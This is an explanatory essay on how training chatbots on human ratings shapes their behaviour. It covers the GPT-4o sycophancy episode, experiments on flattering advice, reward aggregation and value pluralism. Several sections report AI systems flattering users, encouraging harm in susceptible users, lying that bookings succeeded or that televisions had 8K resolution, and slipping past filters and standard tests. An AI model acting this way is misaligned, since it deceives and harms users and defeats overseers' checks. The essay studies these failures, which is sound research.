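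When the tenant rates an answer on the spot, they are partly predicting how well it will work, and they base that prediction largely on the answer itself. So an answer can get a better rating by being useful, or by making the tenant more hopeful than the facts justify.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI, it also tended towards "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions, none of which the company had intended.

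OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer, dated 2 May, describes the training. OpenAI tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

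OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. The company called this an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

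OpenAI didn't give the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a careful answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.4, while users' ratings give the careful answer 0 and the flattering answer 1. If one change gives the ratings 20% of the weight and leaves the main signal with 80%, the careful answer wins by 0.80 to 0.52. If a second change moves another 20% of the weight to the ratings, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.60, even though either change alone would have left the careful answer ahead.

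OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The results of its automated tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users rather than harm to ordinary users.

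The user trial was a weak check for another reason. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for those thumbs ratings, so a model that earned them through flattery could do well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

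OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users opt in to earlier trials and announce even subtle updates.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that training a model on users' own judgements makes it more sycophantic than training it on those of independent raters. But the evidence is weak, because several things changed at once and neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

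### What does flattering advice do to people?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with their users and how this affects people's judgement. They studied approval of users' actions rather than agreement with factual mistakes. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's words but still tells them what they want to hear.

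The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for everyday advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They then used an AI judge to measure how often each model approved of the user's action, leaving out answers that neither explicitly approved nor disapproved.

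On the everyday requests for advice, the models approved of the user's action about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for people, a gap of 48 percentage points. They also approved in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the harmful statements. The paper's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a gap in percentage points. In relative terms, the models approved more than twice as often as people on the everyday requests.

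The comparison depends heavily on who the humans are. For everyday advice, they were professional columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit answers, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the forum posts, the human rate was 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The average also seems to assume that people would approve of none of the harmful statements.

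Approval can be hard to recognise. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The chatbot replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. It sounded neutral and never said that the user was right.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either approve or disapprove of their actions. The approving chatbot sided with users about as often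 as leading commercial models do.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after approving replies minus the average after disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
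| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment but still clear. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these ratings. People who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

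People nevertheless rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. They also said they were more likely to return to that source with similar questions, by about 13% in the live chat.

Cheng and colleagues' results show that users' quality ratings would reward flattery, so using them as the reward in training would make approval of the user more common. But the researchers didn't train any models on people's ratings, and their results don't show that such ratings made the 11 models flattering. Models can also learn to agree with users from paid raters' comparisons or earlier stages of training.

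### How far do these results reach?

The experiments recorded people's stated intentions immediately after they read a reply or finished a chat. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants apologised or whether the relationship recovered. They also focused on fairly minor conflicts, to avoid distressing anyone, and all the participants lived in one country.

Every participant received either approval or disapproval, so the gap might arise because approval made people more self-righteous, because criticism made them more apologetic, or both. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so someone who came away feeling more in the right may have been in the right. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement, because many independent readers had already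 blamed the character whom participants were playing.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised other doubts in a letter to *Science* in July 2026, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference", a stronger claim than the experiments support. Meng also questioned the human baseline, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

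In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be impartial. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still an open question whether friends and relatives would side with the user more often or less often.

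Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human baseline. A model's flattery is no better for a user's judgement if the user's friends are just as flattering.

Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot could seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that developers can separate warmth from approval, since tone didn't change how the replies affected people's judgement. But participants generally rated approving replies higher, so a kind but critical chatbot would probably still get fewer thumbs-ups.

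### When users' ratings are the whole reward

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one signal among several. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when such ratings are the main source of reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated answers and repeated the process.

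Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits this kind of data because, unlike DPO, it learns from individual answers marked good or bad.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which harmful behaviour could earn good ratings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
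- In a booking task, the software that made bookings failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to put the user off the trip with remarks about the weather.
- Users in a third setting were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
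- When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic, especially in the therapy-style chats, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2%. Each user's description hinted at whether they were gullible, dependent on the chatbot or independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions no longer said that the susceptible users were gullible.

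The model treated people differently because doing so earned more reward. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement a reward of 1 and sound advice 0, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98, while encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else sound advice earns 1.

The gain is small, but being rare doesn't protect these users much. Under the reweighting formula, if a prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the odds of a harmful answer depend on the rewards for that prompt, not on how many similar users there are. In practice, training needs enough of these conversations to learn from, though 2% was enough in this experiment.

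Training on paid raters' judgements makes this kind of targeting harder. The model usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A user reveals much more during a conversation, and a chatbot with memory may have a lot of information about the user before the conversation starts.

### Why the safeguards did badly

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training. In the therapy-style chats, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total.

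The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. A traveller left without a ticket would discover a false confirmation, but a discouraging remark about the weather might never look suspicious.

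In the therapy-style chats, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to give harmful answers. The filter had let through borderline conversations, and training on these was enough to push the model towards more harmful answers.

Standard tests rarely detected the harmful behaviour. Training on users' ratings often left scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, even in models that had learned to encourage harm. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on those scores could conclude that the model had become safer. To detect the behaviour, a test would have to include the kinds of user the model had learned to treat differently.

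No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers wrote the conditions under which harmful answers earned good ratings. They call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real users would reward such answers. They show that if some users would, and the model can recognise them, a good average across all users does not guarantee that the model treats each of them well.

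### The lawsuits against OpenAI

US courts may have to decide who is responsible when an agreeable chatbot harms someone. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and alleges that it is particularly dangerous for adolescents.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also allege OpenAI wanted people to spend more time with the chatbot.

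OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT, would keep improving them, and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

These are allegations, and the states describe a deliberate design, while OpenAI described an unintended side effect in April 2025. Preference training makes the two harder to tell apart, because a developer can deliberately reward users' approval and end up with a flattering model without ever deciding that it should flatter them. An earlier letter from state attorneys general, which the Iowa Attorney General published, describes this process. It refers to outputs that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of getting better, and its examples closely follow OpenAI's own description of the GPT-4o update.

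### Asking again once the outcome is known

A developer could ask users to rate an answer only after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in *RLHS*. A language model simulates what the user would do after reading an answer and how it would turn out, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the answer.

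Their main test was an online shop. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, when none of the three on offer had it. The researchers scored the outcome as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if it did

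A customer who paid £1,000 when a suitable television was available for £500 would therefore score 0.5.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations to provide the training data. When it judged them before seeing the outcome, training steadily raised customer satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution. When the judge saw the simulated outcome first, satisfaction and the true score rose together, and the chatbot told customers that no television met the requirement.

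The researchers then tested two trained chatbots, each on a separate group of 100 people. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service on a five-point scale. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
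| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

From the first row alone, a developer would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot trained in hindsight. But once people knew the outcome, they rated the other chatbot more than a point lower. Its immediate ratings also had no significant correlation with the true score, so they were not a reliable way to tell good advice from bad.

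Training on hindsight judgements brought some benefits outside the shop. On a separate set of tests, the average score for avoiding invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate judgements. A measure of sycophancy fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

The method works because the simulator determines whether the television has 8K resolution without relying on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome just by claiming that it does. Liang and colleagues argue that this protects the training even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort its predictions.

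The predictions can still be wrong. In the shop, the researchers had a complete table of the products' features, but to simulate the tenant's dispute, a model would need to know the local law, the state of the carpet and how this landlord reacts to threats. If it wrongly assumed that landlords always give in to an angry letter, training would reward the blunt answer.

Real outcomes would avoid this problem, but they are hard to collect. Liang and colleagues point out that it is practically and ethically difficult to expose people to real consequences to find out whether advice was good. A developer would also have to contact the tenant again months later, and the people who replied might not be typical. Even then, the tenant could get the deposit back because the landlord was generous, or lose it after following excellent advice. The developer would also never see what would have happened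 if the tenant had received the other answer, whereas a simulator can simulate the results of both answers.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is easier to collect than their judgement in hindsight, but it isn't the same, because a user who never hears the other side of a quarrel may stay satisfied for years. Cheng and colleagues' participants were also more willing to return to the approving chatbot, so a developer that measured long-term satisfaction by how often people came back could reward flattery again.

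People rating advice in hindsight can also miss the harm done by advice not to act. In Liang and colleagues' test with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Williams and colleagues' booking model could benefit in the same way, because travellers it discouraged would never find out what the trip would have been like.

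## Whose preferences does the reward represent, and is that fair?

Knowing the outcome would help the tenant judge an answer, but it wouldn't make the tenant and the landlord want the same answer. Well-informed people with time to think still disagree about what a chatbot should say, but ordinary preference training gives each answer a single score for all of them.

### A small gain for most, a large loss for some

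Suppose a chatbot can give tenants answer A or answer B, which adds a paragraph about free legal help to A. For the 60% of users who can afford a lawyer, A is 1 unit better because it is shorter. The other 40% need the paragraph and lose 5 units without it. If everyone votes for the answer that suits them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet switching everyone from B to A lowers average welfare by 1.4 units per person (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4).

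The reward gap would be the same if the minority lost only 0.1 units each, but A would then be better on average. Each vote records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Training can then enlarge the majority's lead, as with the two metaphors for time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case. A chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and its developer asks customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but very harmful to those who can't afford college without a grant.

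How consistently people vote for the answer that suits them partly shows how much they care. Someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, while someone with a lot at stake nearly always picks the answer that is better for them. If each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the reward gap, the 60% choose A 73% of the time and the 40% choose it less than 1% of the time. A then wins only 44% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward correctly favours B, but by only 0.24 rather than 1.4. Even this partial correction requires the people choosing to be the ones affected, and a paid rater who has never needed free legal help has nothing at stake.

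### Training as an election

With three or more answers, the result also depends on how the votes are combined. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
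| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three respectable voting rules produce three different winners. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the answers two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the rule breaks the cycle by dropping the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.

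Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is proportional to each answer's average win rate against the others (54% for C, 52% for B and 43% for A). Training raises an answer's score when its predicted average win rate is below its real one and lowers the score when the prediction is too high, so the two rates are equal at the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the order of their real win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

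The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes the usual criticism that this can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. A developer may want a widely acceptable answer when the model gives advice about a dispute. But if raters see only A and B, as in the example about legal help, there is no compromise to choose and the majority's choice wins.

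Adding an answer can change which one wins, even when no voters change their minds. Suppose the language model also writes a reworded copy of B, and voters are evenly split between the two versions. C's average win rate falls to 50.7% and B's to 51.4%, so B now wins. Language models often write the same answer in many ways, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard reward training isn't robust to such near-copies. A developer can correct for this by giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as neighbours.

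Raters can also gain by lying. If two of the nine voters who rank the answers B, C, A claimed to prefer A to C, C would drop to 23 points and their favourite, B, would win with 24. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A single paid rater has little reason to do this, but a campaign group that submitted thousands of ratings might have one.

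Real reward models score all answers with shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score an answer lower than the alternative even when every rater preferred it to that alternative. This can happen when the parameters that best fit all the comparisons together get the unanimous one wrong.

### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best possible average welfare. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that people choose as follows:

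P(a person chooses A over B) = logistic(s × (utility of A − utility of B))

The number s measures how reliably choices follow utility. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

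If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

Suppose people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Then s is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the limit is 2.34.

An example with two groups of users shows why some loss is unavoidable. For 19% of users, answer A is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the other 81%, A is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. The first group almost always chooses A, while the second rejects A only 61% of the time because its preference is so weak. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. The votes therefore don't distinguish A from the other answers, although A's average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

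Ordinary preference training has a worse guarantee. Without any limit on KL divergence, its distortion at this s could exceed 2.34 but can't exceed 5.5. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with s. In the paper's example, nearly all comparisons involve an excellent answer that the reference model almost never gives, so the rewards of the other two answers mostly reflect how each did against the excellent one rather than against each other. The KL limit keeps the excellent answer rare, so training has to favour one of the other two, and it favours the one that a tiny minority loves over the one that is somewhat useful to everyone else. DPO has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparisons are between the reference model's own answers.

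Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the limit of 2.34 with or without a KL constraint. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in a vote, rather than using a single score. For the 23 voters, that mix is B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, so C, the Borda winner, becomes the rarest answer. Users who ask the same question can then get different answers, which seems reasonable for advice on a difficult choice but less so for questions about what the law says.

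These are worst cases over all possible populations, and the paper doesn't estimate the loss among real users. A high average can also hide unfairness. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the rest, but many people would think the first is fairer. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell which of two such answers spreads its benefits more evenly, but two per person are enough under certain assumptions. A developer therefore needs to record which comparisons came from the same rater.

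### Who are the raters?

InstructGPT learned from about 40 contractors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's widely used public dataset of comparisons came from 115 people and is entirely in English. Whether such a small group matters depends on how much people's preferences differ.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose the topics, and the researchers asked them to include some that were controversial or important to their values. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important. But participants were divided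 on whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 out of 100 and a wide spread.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, while a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because rankings varied considerably even between random samples of 100 people.

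Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. In the United States, a model chosen by 100 men tended to be worse for the whole population than one chosen by a representative group of 100 people. A model chosen by 100 white people tended to score slightly better overall but worse with non-white people, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the harm.

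No group could have found a model that suited everyone. Americans chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it was one of the four on offer. That is more than the 25% expected by chance, so people do share some tastes, but they preferred another model's answer more than half the time.

The participants were all English-speaking online workers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models had to keep their answers to about 50 words and are now outdated. The results are therefore better evidence of how much people differ than of which models suit which people.

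### Preferences that raters never get to express

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. A grieving rater might want a reply that draws on their faith, but if every answer is secular, their choice can't reveal that preference.

To find out how common this is, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from valuing security to valuing individual self-expression. The polling company YouGov showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, participants chose between an ordinary chatbot answer and three the researchers had prepared, one at each end of a scale and one balanced.

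In all five countries, the average person scored near the middle, but many people were clearly on one side or the other. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

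The exact percentage is uncertain because an AI judge scored the models' answers, and it was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers already knew. The study first appeared in July 2025, and newer models may differ. It also doesn't show whether the tilt comes from the pretraining text, preference training or the example answers used between the two.

This tilt limits what later training can learn. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one was security-minded 30% of the time. Asking the model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Models trained on comparisons between the more varied answers learned the intended values much better. An AI judge preferred their answers to the original model's about 70% to 90% of the time,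 compared with roughly half when training used ordinary samples. Sampling from 21 different models worked less well than asking one model for variety.

The team used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where the raters disagreed.

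### A better vote

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should borrow from social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. It can help them decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. For instance, a developer could select raters the way some governments select citizens' assemblies, so that the raters resemble everyone the system affects. The researchers expect this to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to catch factual mistakes that a narrower group would miss.

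No voting rule has every property one might want. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, any method of combining rankings must violate at least one of four reasonable conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' preferences are.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
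- No single voter always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the third condition. When two voters lied about A and C in the example above, B overtook C, even though nobody had changed their ranking of B and C. A developer has to give up one of the conditions, and many who use ordinary reward training do so without realising it.

A developer could also give extra weight to whoever would lose most. Some methods train a separate reward for each group of raters, then maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the legal help example, this would select B if the rewards reflected the size of each group's loss. But it could give a small group with extreme views a veto over everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

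Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to be cautious without knowing who belongs to which group. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and training can use the low end. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Using the low end reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at predicting which answers people found helpful fell only from 68% to 66%.

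### A reward for each person

If no single model suits most people, a developer could train a separate reward model for each user. Few users provide enough comparisons for that, so most methods learn a small set of shared components, such as preferences for brevity or formality, and estimate how much weight each user gives them. Training one reward model for each group requires less data from each user, but people in the same group can want very different things.

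Personal rewards work well for matters that affect only the user, such as the length or tone of an answer. For contested questions, Halpern and colleagues note the risk that personal rewards reinforce what people already believe and narrow the information they see. A reward fitted to the angry tenant would probably favour the blunt answer, and one fitted to the landlord would favour an answer that blames the tenant. Neither reward would give any weight to the other person, and both tenant and landlord could go into the dispute convinced they were right.

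Public input into a chatbot's written rules would avoid this problem, because the same rules would apply to tenants and landlords. People may also find it easier to agree on general rules than on particular answers. Factual accuracy and avoiding harm were among the most common themes in the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for a chatbot. But Halpern and colleagues point out that creating a set of rules also involves combining people's preferences, and that somebody still has to decide what to do when two rules conflict. People may all agree that a chatbot should be helpful and fair but disagree about whether it should help the tenant write a threatening letter.

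### Are preferences the right standard?

The best-known argument for combining preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by a utility function, even when outcomes are uncertain, and that the same is true of the AI system's. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

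U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because that is what people would choose if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone.

Someone who accepts this argument still has reason to object to current training, because it doesn't maximise Harsanyi's sum. With equal weights, the sum is 1.4 units per person higher for the answer that mentions free legal help, but a reward fitted to the votes is higher for the answer that leaves it out.

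Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a person's preferences always fit on one scale. Someone choosing between two careers may think neither is better without thinking they are exactly equal. Comparing one person's gain with another's loss is even harder, and utility theory alone doesn't provide a way to do it.

They also argue that satisfying preferences isn't always good, even for the person who holds them. People may want something only because they are misinformed. Their preferences may also have adapted to unfair treatment, as the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued. For example, a tenant who has lost every previous deposit might be delighted with advice that recovers half of this one, even though the landlord owes all of it.

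Majorities can be insensitive as well. If most raters don't notice a particular antisemitic trope, training on their judgements will teach a model that it is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, who are also likely to know more about the harm. In another example of theirs, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. Counting only users' votes leaves out the stories' authors, and a developer might reasonably give them a veto.

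A chatbot can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences are partly formed during the interaction, so satisfying them can't show whether a system respected its users or shaped their wishes to suit itself. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may be an example, since they became less willing to apologise after talking to an approving chatbot. If the chatbot then helped them write an unapologetic letter, it would be satisfying a preference it had helped create.

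Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train an AI system to meet the standards of its role. A good assistant respects the user's values and choices, admits uncertainty about what the user wants, and doesn't help the user harm others. So the chatbot shouldn't exaggerate the tenant's legal rights, even if the tenant would like it to. The researchers point out that developers already do something similar. Raters usually judge how well an answer meets written criteria, such as truthfulness, rather than how much they personally like it. Their choices are then evidence of whether the answer meets a standard, and the reward never really measured anyone's own preferences.

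### Who decides, if preferences don't?

One objection to dismissing a preference as misinformed or adapted to injustice is that the developer must claim to know better than the person who holds it. Developers also have commercial interests and may share the blind spots of the people they hire. Counting everyone's preferences at least limits developers' power to impose their own values.

One compromise is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Ratings given in hindsight are a simple version of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution, because more information doesn't settle what to do when someone's values change, or when oppression has shaped them. The tenant who expects to lose every deposit might know all the facts and still be content to get half back. Developers also can't observe what people would want if they knew more, so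 someone has to predict it, and the prediction may reflect the predictor's own values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry about developers' power, and warn of "a tyranny of creator values" if one AI system tried to optimise for all of humanity. They propose that the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate its standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, so no single group would have to settle every moral question.

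Negotiation still requires someone to decide who is affected enough to take part, and if the talks fail, the group may have to choose a voting rule and vote. But people would be voting on how the chatbot should treat everyone, rather than on which answer they each prefer. A user who enjoys flattery might still support a rule against it because they know it can impair their judgement. Tenants and landlords who would each choose a one-sided answer for themselves might both prefer a chatbot that describes the law accurately to everyone, since the other side will be using it too.

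Whoever sets the standard would still need to know what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject stated preferences as the final test but still treat them as information about what matters. If tenants keep marking down answers that meet the agreed standard, they may simply dislike bad news, or they may have noticed something its writers missed.

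## Does the trained model come to pursue the reward itself?

Suppose everyone accepts a developer's standard and the raters apply it well. The model could learn to meet the standard, or to work out what the raters will like and give them that. In both cases, the tenant who asks about the worn carpet gets the careful answer. The difference would show only if the model came to believe its raters now preferred blunt answers.

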